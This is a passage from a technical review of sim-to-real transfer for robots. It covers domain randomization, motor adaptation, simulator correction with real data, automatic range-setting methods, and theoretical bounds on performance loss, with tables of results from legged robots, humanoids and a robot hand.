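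The simulator therefore had no mud but could produce forces much like those mud exerts. Coverage here depends on the sequence of forces on the legs, which a simulator can sometimes match without containing the material that causes them. Similarly, a springy knee could reproduce the foot's movement when the shin bent, but not the bend itself.

The explanation is plausible, but Lee and colleagues did not test it. They never trained a policy without the random forces or the low friction and tried it in the mud. In simulation, policies with two seconds of memory climbed higher steps than policies with almost none, and they strayed about a third less from their course under a sideways push of 50 newtons. This fits the idea that the policy detects what its feet have met and adjusts.

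Lee and colleagues conclude that simulating the variety of the physical world may not be necessary. Their results support this for ground that eventually holds the robot up and gives some warning through the legs. The difference between simulated and real ground still made walking less efficient, and the robot used almost three times as much energy per meter in vegetation as on moss. It would probably fail in a bog with no firm bottom, since every simulated hollow had a floor. It also walks off a cliff if commanded to, because it senses the ground only by stepping on it.

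### Half a second of history

The Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon researchers Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, tried to make adaptation faster and more explicit on the cheaper A1. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, has two parts. In simulation, a network compresses 17 facts about the robot's situation, including its payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground, into eight numbers $z$. The walking policy trains with $z$ as an extra input. A second network, the adaptation module, then learns to estimate $z$ from the last half second of movements and commands:

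$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50},a_{t-50},\ldots,x_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the robot's measured state and $a$ its action. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

Kumar's team had the module estimate $z$ instead of the physical quantities themselves because different causes can have the same effect. If a heavy load and weak motors both make the legs sag, the policy needs the same correction whichever is responsible. During training, friction varied from 0.05 to 4.5, payload from 0 to 6 kg and motor strength from 0.9 to 1.1 times standard. The simulator drew new values every two and a half seconds on average, so the module had to keep revising its estimate.

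They compared the method with alternatives in a simulator with slightly wider ranges than in training. The figures are averages over three policies with 1,000 episodes each.

| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Plain domain randomization, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical quantities directly | 56.5% |
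| Rapid motor adaptation with the module switched off | 52.1% |

Plain randomization lost 14 points because it had no information about the conditions, and adaptation recovered most of that loss. Estimating every physical quantity worked worse than estimating none.

The real A1 crossed sand, mud, tall grass and bushes without a failure, though the simulated ground in its training had again been rigid. It succeeded in 90 per cent of runs over an oily sheet with plastic on its feet, 80 per cent over piles of cement or pebbles, and 70 per cent down the stairs of a hiking trail. It carried up to 12 kg, which equals its own weight and is twice the heaviest load in training. When it slipped on the oil, two of the eight numbers changed and stayed changed, but its steps soon returned to their normal rhythm.

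Kumar and colleagues' real-world tests do not show that adaptation beats plain randomization, because they never put the plainly randomized policy on the robot. To avoid damaging the robot, they compared their method only with the manufacturer's controller and with their own policy with its adaptation module switched off. The second comparison is unfair to plain randomization, because the policy had trained with information that it no longer received. Without the module, the robot rarely fell with loads above 8 kg, but it also stopped moving forward. Each indoor success rate came from only five trials. Kumar and colleagues say that the adapting robot also fell sometimes, after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

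*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extended the method to Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. To handle errors in the module's estimates of $z$, the policy trained further with those estimates in place of the true $z$. Cassie then walked on foam and on slippery and rough ground, and towed a load, without any more training.

### Hiking with a map that may be wrong

A robot without vision has to walk slowly because it detects a step only when its foot hits it. Adding cameras creates another problem, because depth sensors misjudge surfaces that are hard to walk on. They may detect the top of deep snow, even though the foot will sink below it, or mistake tall grass for a wall. A shiny metal floor can appear to contain a trench.

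In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a map of ground heights built from its depth sensors, and trained the policy on maps that were often wrong. They randomized the robot's masses and starting posture, pushed its body, and occasionally made its feet slippery. The map had ordinary errors in 60 per cent of episodes. In 30 per cent, they shifted the heights around each foot by large amounts, to imitate soft ground or a robot that had lost track of its position. In the remaining 10 per cent, the noise made the map useless. They also shifted the heights of whole patches of ground, to imitate the edge of a snowfield or a stand of plants.

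The simulated ground was still hard, so Miki and colleagues represented snow by the errors it causes in the map. A network with memory learned how much to rely on the map, based on what the legs had recently encountered. In one test, the real robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid to its sensors. The robot's internal estimate of the ground height started at the height on the map, fell when the foot sank, and stayed low after the foot left the foam.

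ANYmal then hiked a 2.2 km mountain loop in Switzerland, with 120 meters of climbing and slopes of up to 38 per cent. The robot finished in 78 minutes, close to the 76 estimated by a hiking planner, and never fell. People helped only to reattach a shoe and change the batteries. Vision also doubled the robot's speed on flat ground, from 0.6 to 1.2 meters per second, and let it climb steps of up to 30.5 cm, whereas the 2020 policy began to fail at 20 cm. With its sensors covered, it bumped into the first stair and landed hard on the way down, but it stayed upright.

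Training also revealed a flaw in the simulator, which at first stored the ground as a grid of heights and so gave the stairs slightly sloping faces. The policy learned to use these slopes, an advantage that adding noise to the map would not have removed. It transferred poorly until the team rebuilt the stairs from boxes.

Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might still step off a cliff and fall. When the sensors can't see the ground beyond an edge, the map has a gap, and the policy treats the gap as continuous ground. The researchers suggest teaching the robot to probe uncertain ground with a foot.

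### Humanoids

A humanoid has a high center of mass over two small feet, so errors that a four-legged robot absorbs can tip it over. Randomization is now standard for these robots, according to *FADA* (2026). In *M3imic*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a typical current method to train one policy that makes the Unitree G1, a 1.35-meter humanoid, copy human movements. They ran it on the real robot with no further training.

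| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Pushes | sudden change in body speed of up to 0.5 m/s |
| Mass of the central body segment | 0.8 kg lighter to 1.2 kg heavier |
| Center of mass of that segment | shifted by up to 10 cm |
| Default joint angles | shifted by up to 0.01 radians |
| Error in measured body orientation | up to 0.05 radians |
| Error in measured turning rate | up to 0.2 radians per second |
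| Error in measured joint angles | up to 0.01 radians |
| Error in measured joint speeds | up to 0.5 radians per second |

Simulators now usually apply a push as an abrupt change in speed, which is simple to do. For a 30 kg robot, a change of 0.5 meters per second is equivalent to a force of 250 newtons for 0.06 seconds, a little stronger than the Minitaur's hardest shove. The error in joint speed is the same as ANYmal's in 2019. Other ranges vary from team to team. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) uses pushes of the same size but keeps friction at or above 0.3, and it shifts the torso's center of mass by at most 2.5 to 5 cm, depending on the direction.

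The policy of Lu and colleagues completed up to 98.4 per cent of unfamiliar movements, but only in simulation. Tests on real humanoids still reveal problems that the randomization ranges missed. When *HuMBLE* (2026) first ran its final policy on a G1, the ankles were too stiff, and training had to include rougher ground, with random heights every 10 cm, to soften them. *HuMBLE* also randomized joint friction for another humanoid, the Atlas R1, because its ankle linkage tends to stick. These policies needed no training on the robot, but their designers had adjusted the simulator after watching a robot.

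Engineers also randomize faults. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) occasionally cuts the torque of a simulated joint during training to imitate a partly failed motor. It also adds random pushes to the robot and gaps to the camera's depth image.

### Correcting the simulator with real data

Wide ranges tend to make a policy cautious, which is a serious drawback for a robot that has to jump or kick. The alternative is to bring the simulator closer to the particular robot. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this for the G1 in four steps:

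1. Train a policy in simulation, with basic randomization, to copy a human movement.
2. Run it on the real robot and record the movement with motion capture.
3. Train a second network, $\pi^{\Delta}$, which adjusts the commands in the simulator until the simulated robot moves as the real one did.
4. Keep this network fixed inside the simulator, train the first policy further there, and install only that policy on the robot.

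In step 4, the simulator follows

$$s_{t+1}=f\big(s_t,\;a_t+\pi^{\Delta}(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

If the real motors are too weak for a jump that succeeds in simulation, $\pi^{\Delta}$ learns to weaken the leg commands. The simulated jump then fails too, and the policy must learn a jump that works with weaker legs.

Such a correction can represent errors that adjusting ordinary settings cannot remove. Gao's team took movements from one simulator and replayed them in another, treating the first as a stand-in for reality. After one second, the robot's body was out of position by 81 mm on average. Adjusting the mass, balance and motor settings for the best match reduced the error only to 78 mm, while the learned correction reduced it to 38 mm.

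Real data was harder to get. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recordings, but the violent movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke. The team settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is particularly hard to model. This reduced the real robot's average error on a kick from 61 to 50 mm. On a balancing movement not included in the recordings, it fell from 159 to 112 mm. The comparison was with the policy from step 1, so the experiment does not show how well wider randomization would have done.

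Correcting only the simulator's motors takes less work. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, fitted a motor model using only the commanded angles and the measured motion of the joint. Their simulator calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the whole movement, and they adjusted the parameters until the simulated joint followed the real one. The average error in joint position was 0.0075 radians, about half that of a model trained on torque measurements from a test stand. Over ten runs on the real robot, a walking policy trained with the fitted motors went 46 per cent farther than one trained with the simulator's default motors, and strayed 75 per cent less in rotation. Again, the comparison did not include a policy trained with wider randomization ranges.

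Many teams combine the two approaches. *ReLoco* (2026) uses measured motor behavior to train Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5 kg humanoid, and also randomizes contact, inertia, motor settings and delay. Tan's team did essentially the same with the Minitaur.

Correcting a simulator with real data, unlike randomization, requires a policy that already works reasonably well on the robot. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt with Digit, a two-legged robot whose original policy fell every time it tried to walk backwards. The procedure adjusted the simulator until its data resembled the recordings, and the easiest way to do this was to make the simulated robot fall too, through changes that had no physical meaning. Policies trained further in that simulator still fell when walking backwards. Falls also provide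 poor data because a robot that has lost its balance can go down in many ways, and the recordings contained no successful backward steps to learn from.

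## How wide to randomize, and when to measure instead

Engineers chose most of the ranges in the tables so far by judgment, and the ranges differ widely. Peng's team varied the puck's friction by a factor of fifty, while OpenAI's 2018 team varied surface friction by only 30 per cent either way. Choosing a range is hard because it can be too narrow or too wide.

The two-fingered gripper's real block has a friction coefficient of 0.35 and needs a grip of 7.0 N. A policy trained on coefficients from 0.4 to 0.6 learns a grip of 6.1 N and drops the block. Training on 0.3 to 0.7 gives 8.2 N, which holds it. Training on 0.1 to 0.9 also covers the real block, but the policy squeezes with 24.5 N, three and a half times what the block needs. If the fingers can press with at most 20 N, they can't hold a block with a coefficient below about 0.12, so some training episodes in this range have no solution.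 An engineer who measures the friction to within 0.02 can train on 0.33 to 0.37 and get a grip of 7.4 N.

### What narrow and wide ranges cost

Too little variation often goes unnoticed until the policy runs on a real robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained with no randomization or sensor noise. In a simulator also without either, it stayed upright about as often as the randomized policies, though it rode slightly slower. On the physical bicycle, it vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

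Too much variation shows up earlier, during training, because the policy fails to learn. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), Chebotar, Handa and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a simulated arm to open a cabinet drawer and randomized only the cabinet's sideways position. The arm learned the task when the position had a standard deviation of 2 cm. With wider spreads, up to 10 cm, it reached for the handle but never opened the drawer. In another task, the arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole, and wide ranges produced pegs too big for the hole and ropes too short to reach it.

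The drawer policy received the position of the handle as an input, so its difficulty came from having more situations to master in the same 200 rounds of training, not from compromising over something it couldn't sense. So wide randomization can hurt in two ways. It forces a policy to compromise when the policy can't tell which simulated world it is in, as with the gripper, and it requires more training even when the policy can tell.

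*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared no randomization with four increasing widths on a set of simulated tasks. Narrow randomization often worked better than none, but going wider could undo the gain, and the best width depended on both the task and the learning algorithm. A general rule such as "20 per cent either way" is therefore unlikely to work, and several groups have tried to set the ranges automatically.

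### Widening the ranges automatically

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) is the procedure OpenAI used for the Rubik's cube. Each parameter $\xi_i$ has a lower end $l_i$ and an upper end $h_i$, and the simulator draws values evenly between them. Akkaya and colleagues adjust the ends during training as follows:

1. Set both ends of every range to the value calibrated on the real robot. Training starts in a single simulated world.
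2. In some episodes, chosen at random, run a test. Draw all the parameters as usual, then pick one parameter and one end of its range, and set that parameter exactly to that end.
3. Count how many targets the policy reaches, and store the count with earlier ones for the same end.
4. Once there are enough counts, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the end inward. Then discard the counts and start again.
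5. In all other episodes, draw every parameter from its present range and train normally. The policy also learns from the test episodes.

The two ends move separately. If the hand copes with heavy cubes but drops light ones, the range grows only upward.

After step 1, the loop uses no information from the real robot. A range stops growing when the policy can no longer perform well enough, whether or not the values are still plausible. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the Rubik's cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The real hand will never operate under such gravity, but training with it may help the policy tolerate smaller errors in weight or motor strength.

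To track the overall width, the team used an entropy measure,

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(h_i-l_i),$$

where $d$ is the number of randomized parameters. This is the average logarithm of the widths, in units called nats per dimension. A single value means little because it depends on the units of each parameter, but differences are informative: a rise of 0.69 means that the ranges have doubled, on a geometric average.

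The clearest test used the block-turning task. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand, with a maximum of 50 targets in a row per trial. All the simulated scores below use the hand-chosen ranges from 2018.

| Policy | Training time | Entropy | Mean targets, simulation | Median targets, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first reported | | | 43.4 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | | | 33.8 | 2 |
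| Newly trained, hand-chosen ranges | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | long run, more computers | 0.305 | 45.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | long run, more computers | 0.393 | 46.7 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on hand-chosen ranges and "large", because both had the same network, computing power and training time. They scored about the same in simulation. On the real hand, the policy trained on hand-chosen ranges reached a median of 1 target, while "large", trained on ranges at least 1.6 times as wide on average, reached 11.5.

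The hand-chosen ranges were at a disadvantage. The team had spent months tuning them for the 2018 hand and simulator, and did not retune them after the changes that presumably made the old policy perform worse. The experiment is good evidence that wide ranges can help a policy work despite changes no one has measured, but it does not show that ADR would beat carefully retuned ranges.

The other rows are harder to interpret because the "small", "medium" and "large" policies come from three points in one training run, so the later ones had more practice as well as more variety. The two biggest runs had still more of both. With ten trials each, the medians of 11.5 and 12.5 are effectively equal, but the jump to 42 is too large to dismiss as noise.

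Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the gradual widening mattered, or only the final ranges. In simulation only, they took the ranges ADR had reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at each width. Policies took longer to learn when the fixed ranges were wider, and policies trained with ADR learned faster than all of them. The team suspects that on a hard enough task, a policy that started at full width would never learn, because it would almost never succeed and so would get no useful reward.

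A later method, *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), widens the whole distribution at once instead of testing one edge at a time. It makes the distribution as broad as possible while keeping the policy's performance above a set level. It also needs no real data, and on a real seven-jointed arm it outperformed the methods it was compared with.

### Practicing where the policy is weak

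Active domain randomization keeps the ranges fixed but changes how often training samples each part of them. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) begins with a simulated moon lander whose engine strength varies from 8 to 20. Weak engines make landing harder, and a policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than one trained evenly on all of it. To find difficult settings automatically, the method runs the same policy in a standard simulator and a randomized one, and trains a second network to tell the two recordings apart. Training then favors the settings where the difference is easiest to detect, on the reasoning that the policy has not yet learned to handle them. On two tasks with a small real arm, policies trained this way did as well as or better than evenly trained ones, and their results varied less. The method still depends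 on sensible ranges. When the team first allowed engine strengths as low as 6, where a safe landing is almost impossible, training concentrated on those cases and produced bad policies.

### Fitting the ranges to a real robot

SimOpt (Chebotar and colleagues) uses a few runs on the real robot to adjust the randomization ranges. It trains a policy on a fairly narrow distribution, runs it three times on the robot, and then runs the same policy in 9,600 simulated worlds. The distribution shifts toward the worlds whose recordings most resemble the real ones. Each shift is limited, because a policy gives unreliable information about worlds very unlike those it trained in. Then the cycle repeats. The real runs don't require measuring reward, only readings that the simulator can also produce. The arm at first missed the hole with the peg on its rope, but after two cycles it got the peg in on 18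 of 20 trials. After one cycle, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials. In simulation, SimOpt started from a narrow range and took five cycles to find a cabinet 22 cm from its expected place. A fixed range wide enough to include that position had been too wide to learn from.

Matching the recordings is only an indirect way to get a policy that works. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, therefore searched directly for the distribution whose trained policy earned the highest return on the target system. In tests where one simulator stood in for reality, returns rose by an average of 102 per cent for a hopping robot and 80 per cent for a walking one. The search started from a crude distribution, with the same variance for every parameter, so there was plenty of room to improve. The search also takes a lot of work,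 because every distribution it considers requires training a policy and testing it on the target.

DROPO, by Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), needs only one set of recordings from the robot, which can come from a person guiding the arm by hand. For each moment in a recording, it places the simulator in the recorded state, applies the recorded action under many randomly drawn parameters, and fits a bell curve to the resulting next states. It then adjusts the center and spread of every parameter to make the real next states as probable as possible under these curves. DROPO maximizes probability instead of minimizing average error because minimizing the average always shrinks the distribution to a single point. If $J(\xi)$ is the error with parameters ξ, then $\mathbb{E}[J(\xi)]\ge\min_\xi J(\xi)$ for any distribution. A setting called ε determines how much unexplained variation counts as sensor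 noise. If ε is too small, the parameter ranges widen to explain the noise, and if it is too large, they shrink to single values and the method becomes ordinary system identification.

In a test where a real arm pushed a box weighted with steel bolts on one side, DROPO fitted its ranges to 13 seconds of hand-guided motion. It beat two earlier fitting methods and hand-picked ranges, bringing the box as close as 2 cm to its target. The ranges it found were tiny, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a gram for the box's mass. The main competing method, which always fits single values, put the center of mass on the opposite side of the box along one axis. Most of DROPO's advantage on this task therefore probably came from better estimates rather than from randomization. Along the other axis, DROPO's estimate was at the limit of its search range, so the best value may lie outside it.

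The benefit of randomizing over a range was clearer in a simulated version of the task, where the box's properties changed from one trial to the next. There, even hand-picked wide ranges beat the competing method's single values.

### Spending a fixed amount of robot time

These methods combine measuring with randomizing, so they don't show which of the two helps more. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, varied them separately on a pendulum that a weak motor has to swing upright. A second simulator stood in for the real robot. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for each.

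They made between 0 and 50 measuring runs, in which the motor pushed at random, and estimated the mass and length from noisy readings. They then trained policies either at the estimate alone or over a band of up to 50 per cent on each side of it, with ten training runs for each combination. The return is a sum of penalties, so values closer to zero are better.

| Measuring runs | Simulated worlds used in training | Return |
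|---|---|---|
| 0 | initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | up to 50% either side of the guess | −764 |
| 0 | every plausible value, including the true ones | −749 |
| 5 | estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | estimate only | −337 |

Ten measuring runs removed most of the loss, and forty more added almost nothing. Randomizing in a band around the initial guess did not help, and could hardly have helped, because the band stopped at a mass of 1.5, short of the true value. The range in the row below did contain the true pendulum, but the policy still did no better than one trained on the wrong guess. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a single policy for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on each of them.

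Once any real data was available, widening the randomization band always reduced performance. A 20 per cent band lowered it by 18 to 35 points, and a 50 per cent band by 165 to 198. This was true even with rough estimates, whose combined error fell only from 1.12 to 0.64 because sensor noise biased the fit.

The result held at other noise levels, though with noisier sensors the benefit took closer to fifty runs to level off. When the true pendulum was further from the initial guess, the only difference was that randomizing did help if no measurements were taken.

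Rizvi and Tomar's simulator used exactly the same equations as the pretend robot, only two numbers were unknown, and the measuring runs could identify both. They expect randomization to help more when the simulator's equations are wrong.

### Why the hand and the pendulum disagree

OpenAI's hand performed better as its randomization ranges widened, while Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum performed worse. Rizvi and Tomar did not try OpenAI's best option, a method that adapts the ranges. OpenAI did not try their best option, which for the hand would have meant narrow ranges around fresh measurements. Still, the two tasks differ in enough ways to account for most of the disagreement.

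One difference is the number of unknowns. The pendulum study compared its recordings with a grid of 61 masses by 61 lengths, or 3,721 combinations. The same grid for five unknowns would have about 845 million. More efficient searches can handle more unknowns. Tiboni and colleagues fitted 18 parameters at once, but they expect this to become impractical in scenes where several objects interact. A robot hand manipulating a Rubik's cube is well beyond the reach of such searches, and OpenAI's team left most of its parameters to ADR.

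The effect of a wide range also depends on whether the policy has memory. The pendulum policy apparently had none, so it needed a single way of pushing that worked for every mass and length. OpenAI's policies had an LSTM, which let them in effect measure some of the conditions as they worked. With memory, a wide range hurts performance mostly in the first few seconds, as the simulated hand's slow first flip of the cube suggested. The simulated A1 likewise did better once it could estimate its conditions.

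Results with wide randomization also depend on computing power. Each pendulum policy trained for 75,000 steps, and Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that the widest band may have needed more. OpenAI's ADR policy was nearly useless on the real hand after half a day of training and good only after two weeks, and the best one came from a much longer run. A team with only enough computing power for the half day would have concluded that ADR doesn't work.

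The last difference is structural mismatch, when no parameter values make the simulator's equations match the real robot. Measuring can then only find the best values for the wrong equations. A single estimate trains the policy on one wrong set of values, while a range at least keeps it from relying on any one of them. In a simulated test with a deliberately wrong mass that it could not correct, DROPO widened its ranges for the other masses, and the resulting policies transferred well. But varying ANYmal's simulated body did not make up for a bad model of its motors.

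Wide ranges also suit a robot that changes. A measurement describes the machine only as it was on the day someone took it.

In practice, most teams measure first and then randomize. Lee's lecture notes advise identifying the important dynamics and the motors' behavior as accurately as practical, then randomizing around what remains uncertain. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives much the same advice, and Tan's team worked this way on the Minitaur in 2018. Even ADR starts from calibrated values. After measurement, little is left to randomize in a task that needs speed or precision and has a few steady, measurable unknowns. Much more remains uncertain when a robot hand manipulates an object through many sliding contacts, so the policy needs memory and a lot of training. Lee adds that the ranges should reflect how parameters depend on each other, since a wet floor, for example, is both shinier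 and more slippery.

### The list of parameters

All of these procedures start from a list of parameters that a person wrote, and none of them adds to it. ADR widens the ranges on the list, active domain randomization chooses among them, and SimOpt and DROPO fit them. Tiboni and colleagues say that they chose their parameters by hand from knowledge of the task, and that this gets difficult when such knowledge is limited. Listing every parameter doesn't solve the problem, because it takes more computation and can create impossible combinations that make the simulator unstable.

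Engineers can't randomize some quantities even if they think of them. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that simulators often don't allow the softness of contacts to change during training, and that their simplified motor models leave out effects such as uneven friction inside gears.

The entropy measure does not detect such a gap. It averages over the parameters on the list, so it can rise while something important stays fixed or absent. OpenAI's team suspected that its 2018 robot hand struggled with a sphere because the settings that govern rolling never varied. If so, wider ranges for mass, gravity and sliding friction would have raised the entropy without correcting how the simulated sphere rolled.

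## What has been proved, and under which assumptions

Any proof that randomized training will work on a real robot has to assume something about how the robot relates to the simulator's randomized parameters. Chen and colleagues made the simplest assumption, that the robot behaves exactly like one of the simulated worlds, and derived limits on how much performance a policy can lose when it trains without real data. Most later proofs rest on some form of the same assumption.

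### A set of worlds

Chen's team treats the simulator as a set of $M$ worlds with the same states, actions, rewards and starting point. The worlds differ only in their physics, meaning the probability of reaching each possible next state after a given action in a given state. Each training episode lasts $H$ steps and is equally likely to take place in any of the worlds. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the policy can remember the whole episode.

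The real robot is one of the $M$ worlds, and nobody knows which. The gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{real}},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is the total reward that policy π collects on the robot, on average, and $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is the total for the best possible policy for that robot. An engineer could find that best policy only by knowing the robot's physics exactly. (The loss defined in Aljalbout's survey is a different quantity. It compares one policy in two worlds, while this gap compares two policies on the same robot.)

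The gap cannot exceed $H$. If it grows in proportion to $H$, the policy loses the same share of the reward however long it runs, but if it grows more slowly, the loss per step shrinks toward zero.

The proofs also require training to find the policy with the highest average return over all $M$ worlds, not just a good one. In every world, it must also be possible to get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average, so no mistake is permanent. Chen's team considers this second assumption natural in robotics and gives the example of a mechanical arm, which can change its position or angle in constant time.

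### From a good average to a single world

A policy's average return across worlds is a poor guide to its return in any one world, including the real one. The proofs use a short lemma to bound the loss in each world. If there is a policy that, in every world, scores within $C$ points of the best policy for that world, then the policy with the best average loses at most $MC$ points in any single world, where $M$ is the number of worlds.

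To prove it, let $\ell_i$ be the loss of the best-average policy in world $i$. Its average return is at least as high as the other policy's, so its average loss is no higher than $C$:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_i\le C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_i\le MC.$$

Each $\ell_i$ is at least zero, because no policy can do better in a world than the best policy for that world. A single $\ell_i$ therefore can't be larger than the sum, which is at most $MC$.

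The gripper example shows why the lemma's bound includes the factor $M$. The hundred blocks count as a hundred worlds, 99 ordinary and one oily, so $M$ is 100. The firm grip of 24.5 N loses 16.3 points more than necessary on an ordinary block and nothing extra on the oily one, so $C$ is 16.3. By the lemma, the best-average policy can lose at most 1,630 points more than necessary in any world. That policy is the light grip, which loses 984 points more than necessary on the oily block.

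The lemma is useful because applying it doesn't require knowing what the trained policy does. It is enough to describe some policy, however impractical, that loses little in every world.

### How large the loss can be

Chen's team describes such a policy for worlds that are distinguishable, meaning that for any two of them there is some state and action where their next-state probabilities differ by a total of at least $\delta$. The policy picks two candidate worlds, travels to the place where they differ most, tries the action there many times and discards the less likely candidate. It repeats this until one world is left, then follows the best policy for that world. The loss comes almost entirely from the investigation. Together with the lemma, this gives

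$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(\frac{D\,M^{3}\,\log(MH)\,\log^{2}(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^{4}}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. One factor of $M$ comes from the number of candidates to eliminate, another from having to travel without knowing which world's routes are right, and the third from the lemma. $H$ appears only inside logarithms, so a run a thousand times longer than 1,000 steps raises the bound by a factor of eight at most. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the proof so that $H$ appears in only one of the logarithms.

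If some worlds are nearly identical, no amount of testing may separate them. Chen's team then uses an optimistic policy. It assumes that the real world is the remaining candidate with the highest promised reward, follows the best policy for that candidate, and discards the candidate once the observed outcomes stray too far from its predictions. Either the promised reward arrives, or the evidence against the candidate builds up. The bound becomes

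$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, a run four times as long halves the loss per step.

A loss of order $\sqrt{H}$ is also unavoidable. Chen's team proves that for any policy with memory, however it was trained, there is a set of $M$ worlds and a choice of the real one for which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. For example, there could be $M$ levers, with a different one in each world giving a reward slightly more often than the rest. The smaller this advantage, the less a wrong pull loses, but the more pulls it takes to find the best lever. When the advantage is the size that makes the total loss largest, that loss grows as $\sqrt{MH}$. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about $M\sqrt{D}$.

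These bounds are numerically weak. With ten worlds, $D=10$ and a hidden constant of 1, the bound for worlds that may be nearly identical drops below the trivial limit of $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps. At fifty decisions a second, that is more than nine hours, while ANYmal's whole mountain hike took 78 minutes. The theorems do establish that the loss per step can approach zero in the long run without any real data, provided the policy has memory. Chen's team argues that without memory, the worst-case loss stays proportional to $H$.

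### Ranges instead of lists

Engineers rarely randomize over ten separate worlds. Friction drawn from 0.3 to 0.7 can take infinitely many values, and a limit of $MC$ is then useless. Chen's team replaces the count of worlds with the chance of drawing a world close to the real one. This needs a smoothness assumption: near the real world, the trained policy's return changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between worlds. The bound is then

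$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\log(H\mathcal{N})}}{\nu}+L\varepsilon\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the probability that a random draw lands within distance $\varepsilon$ of the real world, and $d$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complicated the family of worlds is. With $M$ equally likely worlds, $\nu$ is $1/M$, and dividing by it is the same as multiplying by $M$.

The bound is weak because $\nu$ can be very small. Suppose a simulator has ten independent parameters, and a value counts as near the real one if it falls in a band covering 10 per cent of that parameter's range. The chance that all ten land in their bands is $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$, so the bound multiplies the loss by ten billion. Even with every other factor set to 1, the bound drops below $H$ only for runs longer than $10^{20}$ steps, which would take about 63 billion years at fifty steps a second.

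This is too pessimistic for parameters that hardly matter. If the policy behaves the same across a parameter's whole range, the band can cover that range, and the parameter doesn't lower the probability. With bands covering half of each range, ten parameters give a probability of about one in a thousand. But wider bands raise the other term, $L\varepsilon$, so what matters is how many parameters the policy is sensitive to.

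The upper bound on the loss also rises as the randomization ranges widen, while OpenAI's robot hand performed better with wider ranges. Widening the ranges can bring the real robot inside the family of simulators, and the theorem only applies once it is inside. The actual loss can also fall while the bound rises, so an engineer can't use the bound to choose a range.

The division by $\nu$ is apparently not just an artifact of the proof, because Chen's team gives an example in which the policy does badly in a rare world. In a simplified version, a machine has two buttons and a run lasts 100 presses. The left button gives half a point in every world. The right button gives less than a quarter of a point in 404 worlds and a full point in one. Trying the right button once loses at least 0.25 points in almost every world. The expected benefit is at most about 0.12 points, because the right button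 is better in only one world in 405. So the best-average policy never tries it, and if the real machine is the odd one, the policy loses 50 of the 100 available points. The real world is in the set, training is perfect and every mistake is reversible. The loss occurs because the odd world has no near neighbors to give it weight in the average.

### A mistake that cannot be undone

The assumption that every state can be reached from every other matters even more. Chen's team proves that without it, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$ even when the set of worlds is small and contains the real one.

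Their construction places a delivery robot in a corridor with ten identical doors. One door leads to a room where the robot earns a point at every step. The other nine lead to shafts where it earns nothing and can never climb out. There are ten worlds, each with a different good door, and nothing in the corridor shows which world the robot is in. The robot chooses a door at the first step, goes through it at the second, and stays where it ends up.

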